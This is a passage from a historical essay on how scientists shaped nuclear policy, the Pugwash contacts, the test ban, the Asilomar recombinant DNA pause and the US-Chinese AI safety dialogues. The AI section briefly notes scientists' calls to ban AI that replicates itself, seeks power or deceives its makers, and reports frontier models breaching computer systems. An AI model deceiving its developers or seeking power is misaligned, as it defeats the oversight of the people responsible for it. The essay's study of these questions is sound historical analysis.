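| Leadership | Part-time commission, full-time administrator who could be an officer | Five full-time civilian commissioners |
| Military role | Officers could hold the top posts | A liaison committee |
| Secrecy | Commission decides what to keep secret | A legal category of "restricted data", with FBI checks on everyone given access |
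| Heaviest penalty | 30 years in prison | Death |

The scientists had objected to the security penalties in the first bill, but the law that replaced it contained harsher ones. The new rules on restricted data make it hard to accept the National WWII Museum's claim that the scientists relaxed restrictions on scientific knowledge.

Civilian control was a real but limited change. The new Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) took over from the army in January 1947 and kept custody of nearly all the country's nuclear weapons while Truman was president. From Eisenhower's presidency onwards, the armed forces acquired almost all of them, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, though they still needed presidential authority to use them. Civilian control also did not stop the stockpile from growing. Declassified government figures put it at 9 weapons in 1946, 299 in 1950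 and 1,703 in 1954.

Some of the movement's supporters soon lost patience with the AEC. In 1948 the physicist Louis Ridenour, who had campaigned for McMahon's bill, wrote a furious letter to the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, Ridenour accused the commission of avoiding anything that might upset very conservative members of Congress or the armed forces.

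### How much credit the scientists deserve

In 1948 a legal scholar, quoted by the National WWII Museum, called the scientists "a major political factor" in the legislation. *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* (Bridger, 2011) counts civilian control as the only one of their goals in which they had some success. Much of what later writers say comes from Smith's detailed history. Drueding relies on it but finds it too uncritical of the people it describes.

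Politicians also did much to stop the May-Johnson bill. Senator Arthur Vandenberg used a parliamentary manoeuvre to hold it up in the Senate. McMahon, in Wellerstein's account, took up atomic energy because he wanted an issue that would make his name. The bill's supporters also made mistakes. May allowed only one day of hearings, which gave his opponents a complaint about fair procedure that people could share without understanding nuclear physics.

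The scientists' opposition was probably decisive in stopping the May-Johnson bill. The president, the War Department and the scientists' most famous colleagues had all endorsed it, and May was trying to rush it through. Without organised opposition from people who plainly knew the subject, Vandenberg's delay might have led only to small amendments. The scientists had much less influence on the law that Congress passed. Once the spy scandal broke, Congress kept the civilian commission, which many other groups also wanted, and dropped the openness that mattered most to scientists.

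### International control

Most of the movement's members thought an agreement between countries mattered more than domestic law. In March 1946 a committee under Lilienthal, with technical advice from Oppenheimer, wrote what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. It proposed that a United Nations authority should control the world's uranium and inspect every facility that used significant amounts. Countries would be allowed to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes but not to make weapons. Truman was unenthusiastic about the idea, but the State Department published the report after a leak, and people took it to be American policy.

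Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan at the United Nations that June, and Baruch changed it substantially. He wanted to set penalties for violators in advance and to stop members of the Security Council from vetoing enforcement. The United States would keep its few bombs until the Soviet Union had proved that it was not building any. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union with a plan under which the United States would disarm first and each state would police itself. In July the United States invited Soviet observers to Bikini Atoll, where it tested two more bombs. By September Baruch was telling Truman that agreement was not in sight.

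This looks like an assurance problem, because each side wanted the other to give up its weapons or its secrecy first. Franck's group had expected that, writing that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" could prevent a deal.

They were probably too hopeful. Wellerstein points out that the Soviet Union was working hard on its own bomb throughout the negotiations, and that effective inspection would have required it to become a much more open society. Oppenheimer and others resented Baruch's changes, which they thought were wrecking the plan. Wellerstein finds many of the changes astute, because later arms treaties ran into the same questions about inspection and violations. Baruch's terms gave Stalin an easy reason to refuse, but he probably would not have accepted the original plan either.

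American public opinion could not help much here. The federation could send physicists to see senators three times a week, but it had no way to lobby Stalin. Scientists from the two sides did not begin meeting regularly until the first Pugwash conference in 1957.

### Loyalty investigations

The spy scandal that reshaped McMahon's bill also cast suspicion on the scientists. In the summer of 1946 the National Committee on Atomic Information, which the movement had set up to educate the public, dismissed its head, Daniel Melcher. The committee gave other reasons, but Drueding concludes from FBI documents that its leaders wanted to remove any possible communist influence. Willy Higinbotham, who ran the federation's Washington office, met FBI agents every week in a coffee shop to brief them on the committee's activities, according to Brotherhood of the Bomb's *Notes for Chapter Nine*.

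From 1947 scientists with left-wing connections found it harder to get the security clearances their work required. Congressional investigators accused Condon, who by then headed the National Bureau of Standards, of associating with spies. They never proved the accusation, but he remained under suspicion for the rest of his career. In August 1949 the Senate voted to require an FBI investigation of every student or researcher on an AEC fellowship, as the federation reported in its *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949).

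Security clearances gave the government a power over scientists that it did not have over the League of Women Voters. Officials could revoke a physicist's clearance without proving a crime, and losing it might end the physicist's career. The movement began to police its language, telling members in internal memos to separate their political opinions from scientific facts, as Compton had asked them to do in 1945.

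Members were also losing interest, since they had won their law and the United Nations talks had stalled. As early as February 1948, the federation's *Newsletter* (1948) asked whether an active organisation was really needed and whether the struggle was worth the effort. Drueding dates the effective end of the movement to 1950. The federation survived, with about 30 chapters in the 1950s, but by 1969 it had a budget of roughly $7,000 and a mostly volunteer staff. After the early years, much of its work was defending scientists' civil liberties. Smith thought this valuable, but it was a very different aim from controlling the bomb.

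### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 Act had also given senior scientists an official channel, the AEC's General Advisory Committee, which Oppenheimer chaired and which included Fermi. After the Soviet test of August 1949, some scientists and politicians called for an urgent programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs of 1945. The AEC asked the committee for advice.

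At the end of October, all eight members present advised against the programme, but they disagreed about what should follow. Six thought the United States should commit itself never to build the weapon. Fermi and the physicist Isidor Rabi preferred to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They argued that even without inspectors, the United States would probably be able to detect a test by anyone who broke the pledge. Their proposal resembled a conditional pledge between states and dealt with cheating more directly than the majority's did.

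Three of the five AEC commissioners also opposed the programme. On 31 January 1950 Truman ordered the work to go ahead anyway.

The committee had expertise, official standing and a nearly complete view of the secret information. But the United States had just lost its monopoly on the bomb, and other respected scientists were giving the government the opposite advice. Edward Teller, the programme's leading advocate, thought that if the United States didn't develop the weapon, someone else would. Bridger recounts that Eugene Wigner, who had signed Szilard's petition, later argued that the hydrogen bomb would have existed by 1960 even if Teller had never been born. The advisers could not take their case to the public as the campaigners of 1945 had done, because most of the argument was secret.

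The United States tested its first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952, and nine months later the Soviet Union tested a weapon that drew part of its energy from fusion, so Soviet designers had started well before they saw an American success. This counts against the majority's hope that American restraint would persuade others to hold back. It is weaker evidence against Fermi and Rabi, because nobody ever offered the Soviet Union the pledge they proposed.

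### Oppenheimer's hearing and after

The AEC later used the advice as evidence against Oppenheimer, who had chaired the committee. It suspended his security clearance in December 1953. Its charges included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb and his communist associations before and during the war, many of which the army had known about when it employed him. At a hearing in April and May 1954, Teller testified that he would feel safer if the country's vital interests were in other hands. The hearing board voted two to one against restoring the clearance, and in June the commissioners agreed by four votes to one.

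Oppenheimer had never belonged to the federation. He had defended the May-Johnson bill, urged his staff not to oppose it publicly, and given his advice through official channels. Since that did not protect him, other advisers had reason to be careful. Briggle thinks the case weakened scientists' political influence because it cast doubt on their trustworthiness and independence. The decision against him came from the civilian commission that scientists had campaigned to create.

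Most of the Manhattan Project generation did not break with the government over the bomb. By Bridger's account, they welcomed the new advisory posts that President Eisenhower created after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957. Some of them used those posts to argue for a ban on nuclear tests, and partly succeeded in 1963. But President Nixon dismantled the advisory system after a handful of advisers publicly opposed his plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner.

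The movement's most durable creation was the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which the Chicago scientists started in late 1945 with Rabinowitch as an editor. Several of the people behind it had worked on the Franck Report, and it printed the censored version of that report in May 1946. Rabinowitch edited the magazine until he died in 1973, and it is still publishing. It required no access to government and no clearances. It could outlast the campaign because it needed only a few committed editors, and readers did not have to risk their jobs.

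## Contact between scientists in rival states

After the United Nations plan for atomic energy failed, American scientists still had no way to reach Soviet officials until the Pugwash conferences began in 1957. Scientists from both blocs met there in private, as individuals, and many of them advised their own governments.

Such a meeting can affect policy because its participants can say things that diplomats can't. An adviser can suggest a compromise to see how the other side reacts, without committing his government to it. Scientists can also settle technical questions, such as how small an underground explosion a seismometer can detect, and then explain the answers to officials at home, who trust them more than they would trust a foreigner. None of this affects policy unless the delegates' own governments listen to them.

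### From the manifesto to Pugwash

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, which Albert Einstein had signed days before his death. It warned that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, and it called on scientists to meet and assess the danger. None of its 11 signatories was Soviet, but they included Joliot-Curie, who had turned down Szilard's secrecy plan in 1939 and was by then a prominent communist.

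The industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the first meeting, held in July 1957 in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Of the 22 participants, seven came from the United States, three from the Soviet Union and one from China. Szilard, Rabinowitch and Weisskopf attended. One working group estimated that the previous six years of nuclear tests would raise the incidence of leukaemia and bone cancer by about 1 per cent, or some 100,000 extra cases over 30 years. The figure was uncertain, but scientists from both blocs agreed on it while their governments were still arguing about whether fallout mattered.

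Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist who had worked on the Manhattan Project, ran the organisation until 1973. Its access to policymakers improved quickly. Jerome Wiesner and Walt Rostow went to the Moscow conference in late 1960, weeks before they joined the Kennedy administration.

### Seismometers and the test ban

Each side had to be able to check compliance with a ban on nuclear tests. Explosions in the air spread radioactive debris that other countries can collect. Underground explosions mostly don't, so monitors must rely on seismic waves and tell the explosions apart from earthquakes. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, so the first movement at every seismometer should be upwards. In an earthquake, one block of rock slides past another, so the first movement is upwards at some stations and downwards at others. If the signal is weak, background noise hides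 the first movement.

In the summer of 1958, government-appointed experts from eight countries met in Geneva to work out how well a network of stations could monitor a ban on nuclear tests. They agreed that about 170 land stations, with some ships, could detect explosions down to roughly 5 kilotons, a third the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Between 20 and 100 earthquakes a year would still look like possible explosions, and inspectors might have to visit the sites.

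New findings soon cast doubt on the agreement. American underground tests that October gave weaker signals than the experts had assumed, so the agreed network would miss larger explosions than they had thought. A physicist at the RAND Corporation then calculated that a bomb set off in a huge cavity might produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists suspected that the Americans were looking for reasons to avoid a ban. Some Americans were, including Teller and his allies, who opposed a ban, but the first correction rested on real measurements. Technical findings that both sides have accepted can be revised, and a side that has built its policy on them may see the revision as bad faith.

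The dispute then narrowed to inspections, which Soviet officials regarded as spying. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic seismic stations. The host country would send the records to an international body, so no foreign staff would need to live on its territory. In a letter to Kennedy that December, Khrushchev offered three such stations and two or three inspections a year. The proposal's appearance in his letter so soon after the conference is some of the best evidence that the Pugwash meetings mattered.

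Informal contact also did some damage here. Khrushchev understood from conversations between the two sides' representatives that Kennedy would accept about three inspections. The American negotiator denied having offered so few, and Kennedy wanted eight to ten, later seven. Khrushchev felt misled, and the talks stalled.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 avoided the problem by allowing underground tests. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory, so it needed neither automatic stations nor inspectors. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it.

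In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that contacts between scientists helped persuade Soviet leaders to favour a test ban. A rival explanation relies on state interest alone. The United States and the Soviet Union had just finished large series of tests and could continue testing underground. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders, and both hoped to make it harder for other countries to get the bomb. These interests explain the final terms better, but Evangelista's account does more to explain why Khrushchev had been willing to accept foreign instruments and inspectors at all.

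His case is stronger for 1986, when the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to set up seismometers near the main Soviet test site. The two governments had not reached such an agreement in nearly 30 years of talks. But the group also needed Mikhail Gorbachev, who had stopped Soviet tests and wanted to show that a ban could be checked.

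### Why a defence might be dangerous

In the early 1960s most Soviet officials saw nothing wrong with defences that shot down incoming missiles. At a Pugwash conference in India in early 1964, the American scientists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued that such defences would speed up the arms race.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and a surprise attack would destroy 90% of the other side's, leaving it 100 to retaliate with. If the attacker also has interceptors that can stop 100 missiles, they would be almost useless against a full attack but could stop the whole retaliation, which makes striking first more tempting. To be sure that 100 missiles still get through, the other side needs 200 to survive, so it has to start with 2,000, which means building 1,000 more.

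Soviet delegates at first rejected the argument. The Americans kept making it, at Pugwash and in a smaller Soviet-American group organised by the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty. In June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, made the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who angrily replied that defence was moral and attack was not. Five years later the two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each country to two sites, with 100 interceptors at each site.

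In a 1992 article in *International Organization*, Emanuel Adler credits the spread of arms control ideas to an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and want policy to follow from them. By his account, American strategists and scientists worked out the theory of arms control around 1960 and brought it into the Kennedy administration. It then spread to the Soviet Union, partly through meetings between American and Soviet scientists.

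Soviet leaders also had their own reasons to negotiate. Their missile defence system around Moscow was expensive and worked poorly, and the Americans were ahead in the technology. In June 1968 the US Senate voted to keep funding an American system, and a few days later the Soviet foreign minister announced that his country was ready for talks. The timing suggests that Soviet leaders were bargaining more than responding to persuasion by scientists.

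But a state's interest depends on what its leaders believe. In 1967 Kosygin thought missile defence served the Soviet Union. An American system would not by itself have shown him that both sides were better off without one, and he could have concluded that he needed a bigger defence. By then some Soviet physicists were arguing at home for mutual limits. In July 1967 Andrei Sakharov, a designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote to the leadership in favour of accepting the American proposal to limit defences. Sakharov had not been attending Pugwash meetings, so they were not the only way the idea reached Soviet leaders. Most likely, cost and competition made those leaders look for a way to stop building defences, and the scientists had already given them a respectable argument for doing so.

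### Pauling's petition

Linus Pauling, an American chemist who had signed the Russell-Einstein Manifesto, worked in public. In May 1957 he drafted an appeal for an international agreement to stop nuclear tests, with help from the biologist Barry Commoner and from Condon, the physicist who had advised McMahon's committee. About 2,000 American scientists signed within weeks. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a version with 9,235 signatures from 44 countries, and the total later reached 11,021 from 49 countries.

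Scientists can organise a petition without access to officials, and Pauling's showed that worry about fallout was not confined to one country or to communists. But they could not use a petition to work out how to verify a test ban. Petitioning also put the organisers at risk. In 1960 a Senate subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped collect signatures, and Pauling refused because he feared reprisals against them.

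The 1963 treaty stopped most of the fallout but did not limit the rest of the arms race. A government responding to public alarm about radioactive milk would have agreed to roughly those terms, but so would a government that could verify only that much, so the terms alone don't show which method deserves more credit. The Nobel committee announced Pauling's Peace Prize on 10 October 1963, the day the treaty came into force, while Rotblat and Pugwash did not receive theirs until 1995.

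### Britain's neutral association

The Atomic Scientists' Association, founded in Britain in 1946, tried to inform the public without taking sides. Rotblat and Peierls were among its leaders. Its best-known project was the Atom Train, an exhibition on nuclear physics that toured the country by rail in 1947 and 1948.

The association had members who worked on government projects and members who opposed the bomb, and it could keep both only by avoiding the questions on which they disagreed. It had little influence on policy. A few ministers decided in secret in January 1947 to build a British bomb, so scientists had no bill to fight as there had been in Washington. In 1957 a committee under Rotblat published an estimate of the bone cancers that hydrogen bomb tests might cause, and some of the association's senior figures objected. The association dissolved in 1959.

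Pugwash also tried to look neutral, so neutrality alone doesn't explain the British association's failure. But governments wanted a private view of what the other side's scientists thought, and Pugwash could offer it. The British association could offer officials only the opinions of people the government already employed or could easily consult.

### State-approved delegates

Critics said Pugwash was a channel for Soviet propaganda, and in 1961 the staff of a US Senate subcommittee published a study to that effect. Soviet scientists needed official approval to travel and seldom contradicted their government in front of foreigners. American scientists spoke more freely, so a joint statement might contain more criticism of Washington than of Moscow.

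Official approval also made the Soviet delegates useful, because a dissident could not have carried an argument to the Kremlin. Evangelista adds that the Soviet system made it hard to reach the top leaders but easy for them to act once persuaded. In the United States, scientists could get a hearing quite easily but then lose to a rival agency or to Congress. It is hard to tell whether a Soviet delegate who accepted an American idea had been persuaded or was passing on a decision his government had already made. American participants recalled that some Soviet colleagues privately accepted the case against missile defence while their government still officially rejected that case. That would count as persuasion, though the people who remember it had an interest in believing it.

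Western members also had to stay respectable, because an adviser who denounced his government in public might not get another appointment. This discouraged campaigns like Pauling's. Pugwash could accept that because other people were campaigning. If every scientist had chosen quiet access to officials, politicians would have felt less pressure to listen.

### American and Chinese scientists on AI

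The closest AI counterpart is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which began in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang convened it. Yao and Zhang work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The organisers' own account, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, describes the first four meetings, and Tsinghua's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) covers the fifth.

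| Meeting | What the scientists asked for | Closest US-Chinese official step by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, October 2023 | Coordinated action on safety research and governance | A regular dialogue on AI |
| Beijing, March 2024 | A ban on AI that can replicate or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction | No agreed ban |
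| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, safety guarantees from developers, money for verification | A channel for reporting AI incidents |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | "Red lines" that others can verify, with an international body to coordinate | No such body |
| London, 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | A plan to share testing methods |

After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organisers say officials in Beijing were enthusiastic, but this is weak evidence because officials are often polite to distinguished visitors. Few developers took part. The chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing, and an Anthropic researcher signed in Venice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reports in *AI could soon be beyond our control* that the Venice signatories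 also called for ethical norms for AI engineers like those for doctors and lawyers.

Scientists from the two countries also meet elsewhere. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) includes an interview with R. David Edelman, who had spent seven years in an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. In Singapore in 2025, more than 100 experts from 11 countries agreed on priorities for safety research (*Strengthening global AI Safety*). Chinese researchers contributed to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which covers ways to measure the risk of losing control of a system. The 2026 document is the nearest thing AI has to the seismology of 1958, but it only lists research priorities, and a method that both sides trust is still a long way off.

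The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces how a group of Chinese experts brought concerns about AI safety from abroad into Chinese institutions. It also thinks Beijing backed a national AI safety association mainly to gain a part in global discussions, which raises the old worry about state-approved delegates again.

The US and Chinese governments agreed in May 2026 to hold new talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, they established the dialogue and agreed to create the incident channel (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two countries to use the dialogue to share testing methods (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, he said they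 had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules for AI, while Xi urged coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

The official steps resemble the scientists' milder requests, but events may explain them better. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that the September summit followed months of news about frontier models breaching computer systems. The channel also had an obvious official model in the nuclear risk reduction centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987. Nobody has yet produced evidence like Khrushchev's letter, in which a leader offered something specific that scientists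 from both sides had recently proposed. The harder requests have made no progress. *Pacing the Frontier*, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, warned that developers "could be close to automating AI research". A system that automated this research without human help would cross one of the lines drawn in Beijing.

As of mid-November, officials had not said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Another weakness, according to Al-Sayed, is that private companies build frontier AI, whereas the nuclear centres pass on information about weapons that governments own. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only because the companies reported them. A seismometer abroad can detect a large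 underground nuclear test whether or not the testing state admits to it. The developer's own staff are most likely to notice a serious AI incident early, but few of them attend these meetings.

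## Pausing research by agreement

The scientists who met at Pugwash could only advise their governments, but biologists could decide for themselves which experiments to run. In July 1974 eleven Americans asked colleagues around the world to stop two kinds of genetic experiment until someone had worked out how dangerous they were. By most accounts everybody stopped. Seven months later about 150 people met in California to decide how the work could resume. This pause is the best-known example of a moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to a defined kind of work.

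The experiments used recombinant DNA. To make it, researchers cut a gene out of one organism with an enzyme and join it to a carrier, such as a virus or a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another). A bacterium that takes up the combined molecule copies it each time it divides, and may also make the protein that the gene encodes.

### The experiment Berg gave up

In 1971 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to join bacterial genes to DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. His graduate student Janet Mertz planned to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. When she described the plan at a summer course, her instructor, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) reports that Berg dismissed the worry at first, but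 he talked to colleagues and dropped the experiment a few months later.

SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates. But nobody knew what the virus's genes would do in a bacterium that could spread from one person's gut to another's.

Berg's decision bound only his own laboratory, and the technique was getting easier. Herbert Boyer's group in San Francisco had found an enzyme that left "sticky" ends on the DNA it cut, so that any two pieces would join. In June 1973 Boyer told a conference that he and Stanley Cohen of Stanford had used it to combine two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic. Someone exclaimed, "Now we can combine any DNA," according to Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. On the last morning the participants discussed the risks for about half an hour and voted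 to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, but they did not ask anyone to stop the work.

The academy put Berg in charge. In April 1974 he met six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where, as he remembered it, Norton Zinder said that if they had any guts they would tell people not to do these experiments. Their letter, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to join the signatories in putting off two types:

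- making new plasmids that could give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to produce toxins, that they did not already have
- joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself.

They asked only for careful thought about experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They also wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early in 1975. They acknowledged relying on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

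Time's *DOOMSDAY* found no precedent for such self-policing more recent than the physicists' appeal for secrecy in 1939. The biologists asked for a bigger sacrifice, because a physicist who kept a result secret could still build on it.

Some biologists wanted to go further than the letter. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama stopped plasmid experiments he had already begun and sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits. But Ephraim Anderson, a British specialist in gut infections, was furious. *Nature* had left a word out of its version of the letter, and he thought that version forbade research he had been doing for years.

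### Four days at Asilomar

Berg chose the guests for the meeting, which opened on 24 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 90 were American and 60 came from 12 other countries. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

Three panels had prepared proposals, and the plasmid panel's was a long and strict classification of experiments. Anderson asked that panel's members to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted they had too little experience. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted to end the halt without the panel's restrictions. On the virus panel, Andrew Lewis of the NIH refused to sign his colleagues' report and wrote his own. He wanted experiments with animal viruses to wait for safer carriers.

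Laboratories usually contain germs with physical barriers such as filters and airlocks. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, promoted biological containment as well, which meant weakening the bacteria and their carriers so that they could not survive outside the laboratory. This extra layer of safety addressed the concerns of cautious scientists while offering their impatient colleagues a way to resume work. A group of virus specialists worked late into the night and had drafted a design for a safer carrier by morning.

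On the third evening several lawyers explained how courts might treat an accident, and one suggested that the secretary of labor might end up with authority over the research. By Fredrickson's account, this made the scientists more determined to finish the job themselves. The organisers spent the night drafting a statement. The next day the participants voted overwhelmingly that work should proceed with safeguards, and Berg then called a vote on the whole statement. Four or five people opposed it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen objected that he hadn't seen the final wording.

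The published version, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, matched containment to estimated risk:

| Level | Typical experiments | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from species that do not normally exchange genes | No pipetting by mouth, restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
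| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses, mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, negative air pressure, weakened bacteria and carriers |
| High | Work that might create an organism able to cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, rigorously tested weakened organisms |
| Deferred | Copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, copying toxin genes, or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that makes a harmful product | None considered adequate yet |

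The scientists had very little data to base these levels on. They described them as interim assignments, to be raised or lowered as evidence came in.

### From a conference statement to a condition of funding

The NIH had set up the advisory committee that Berg's group asked for, and the day after the conference it adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Fredrickson, who became NIH director in 1975, issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976. They were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations, as NIH (1976) pointed out.

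The guidelines gave each permitted experiment a physical containment level, from P1 to P4, and a biological containment level, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2 a laboratory had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside. A litre of dense culture can contain a trillion bacteria, so some 10,000 might survive if all of it escaped. The weakened strains therefore could not replace the physical barriers. At EK3 researchers also had to confirm that the bacteria were safe by feeding them to animals.

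The first version of the NIH guidelines bound only research that the NIH funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). But the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* explains that the NIH funded the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could cut off funding to anyone who ignored the rules. Fredrickson also asked journal editors to have authors describe their containment measures.

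He preferred guidelines to a law because he could revise them quickly. Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject between 1976 and 1979, but none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, set up its own committee to review experiments at the local universities. In January 1979, after experiments with *E. coli* had caused no harm, the NIH relaxed its requirements for them. Twenty years after Asilomar, most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reported that millions of these experiments had produced no documented hazard to public health.

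The pause therefore probably didn't prevent a disaster, though nobody could have known that in 1974. It did mean that rules came sooner. The NIH committee began as one of the letter's requests, and the British Medical Research Council set up a working party to decide how to respond to it.

### Why people kept to it

Berg and Singer, who helped to organise the conference, say that all scientists observed the halt. They had an interest in saying so, and no inspectors checked. But a biologist who broke the agreement could have gained little without publishing, because the reward for a discovery was credit for making it first. Publishing would also have exposed the breach to the colleagues who might review the author's next grant application.

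Only a few laboratories could do the work, and their leaders knew one another. Boyer, Cohen and two other signatories, Ronald Davis and David Hogness, were among the people most likely to do the forbidden experiments. By stopping publicly, they gave up research of their own and gave their competitors less reason to fear that a rival would get ahead, which largely dealt with the assurance problem.

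Biologists also had little temptation to break the halt while others observed it. The letter described what was off limits in two sentences, and a biologist could work on almost anything else in the meantime, so Curtiss had to interrupt experiments but not change careers. Everyone expected a meeting within months to reconsider the halt.

Having one dominant funder mattered more after the pause than during it. The NIH had not ordered anyone to stop in 1974, so the threat of losing a grant was at most in the background. From 1976 the agency could use that threat to enforce detailed rules for years, and goodwill alone would probably not have been enough.

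There was also little money at stake, but that was changing fast. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the halt, and that Berg knew about the plan. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In the race that followed to copy the insulin gene, researchers at Boyer's university broke the new rules. Yi sees little evidence that the rules effectively controlled the technology during this race. One known breach doesn't prove that they were ineffective, but the original halt never faced such competition, because it ended before the race began.

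### Judges in their own case

During the meeting, a group called Science for the People circulated an open letter. The group argued that molecular biologists could not regulate the technology wisely on their own, and wanted the halt to continue until the public had a say. The signatories included Jonathan Beckwith, whose team had been the first to isolate a gene, so the organisers could not dismiss them as ignorant of the science. The conference never formally discussed the letter.

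The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says the biochemist Erwin Chargaff similarly complained that the NIH would be regulating research it funded. It also reports that in 1978 the government required the NIH to add lay members to its committee, including the chairman. Fredrickson feared they would not understand the science, but he came to support the change because it calmed the political dispute.

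The critics were right about the process, but the biologists were not lenient with themselves. The rules of 1976 turned out to be much stricter than the hazard required. That is only modestly reassuring, because the same people could have underestimated the risk, and they did not invite many of those who might have corrected them.

They also left out weapons and the ethics of altering people. Berg and Singer write that the organisers deliberately set aside the ethical and legal questions because there was too little time and such uses seemed too speculative. The historian Susan Wright, quoted in Biosafety Now's *spineless again*, thinks the organisers had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses because the conference was meant to support an earlier decision to have the NIH develop voluntary safety controls. The timing fits, since the 1974 letter had asked the NIH for guidelines,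 but this doesn't prove the motive.

A narrow agenda made agreement possible. The participants barely managed to agree on how to classify experiments in four days, and they would probably not have agreed on human genetic engineering as well. But leaving out weapons looks worse in hindsight. Cobb regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons. Five Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly expanding a weapons programme that would use genetic engineering. A voluntary pause enforced through reputation and publication could not have restrained that programme.

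The choice of agenda also shaped later debate. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* describes how American debate moved from the ethics of altering human beings to laboratory accidents and who should regulate them. In a 2025 *Science* essay excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society, J. Benjamin Hurlbut argued that scientific self-regulation of this kind protects researchers' autonomy in the short run but eventually creates distrust. An anniversary meeting that year drew more than 300 people, including social scientists, artists and policymakers, and put biological weapons on the programme, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*.

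### Bird flu: 60 days that became a year

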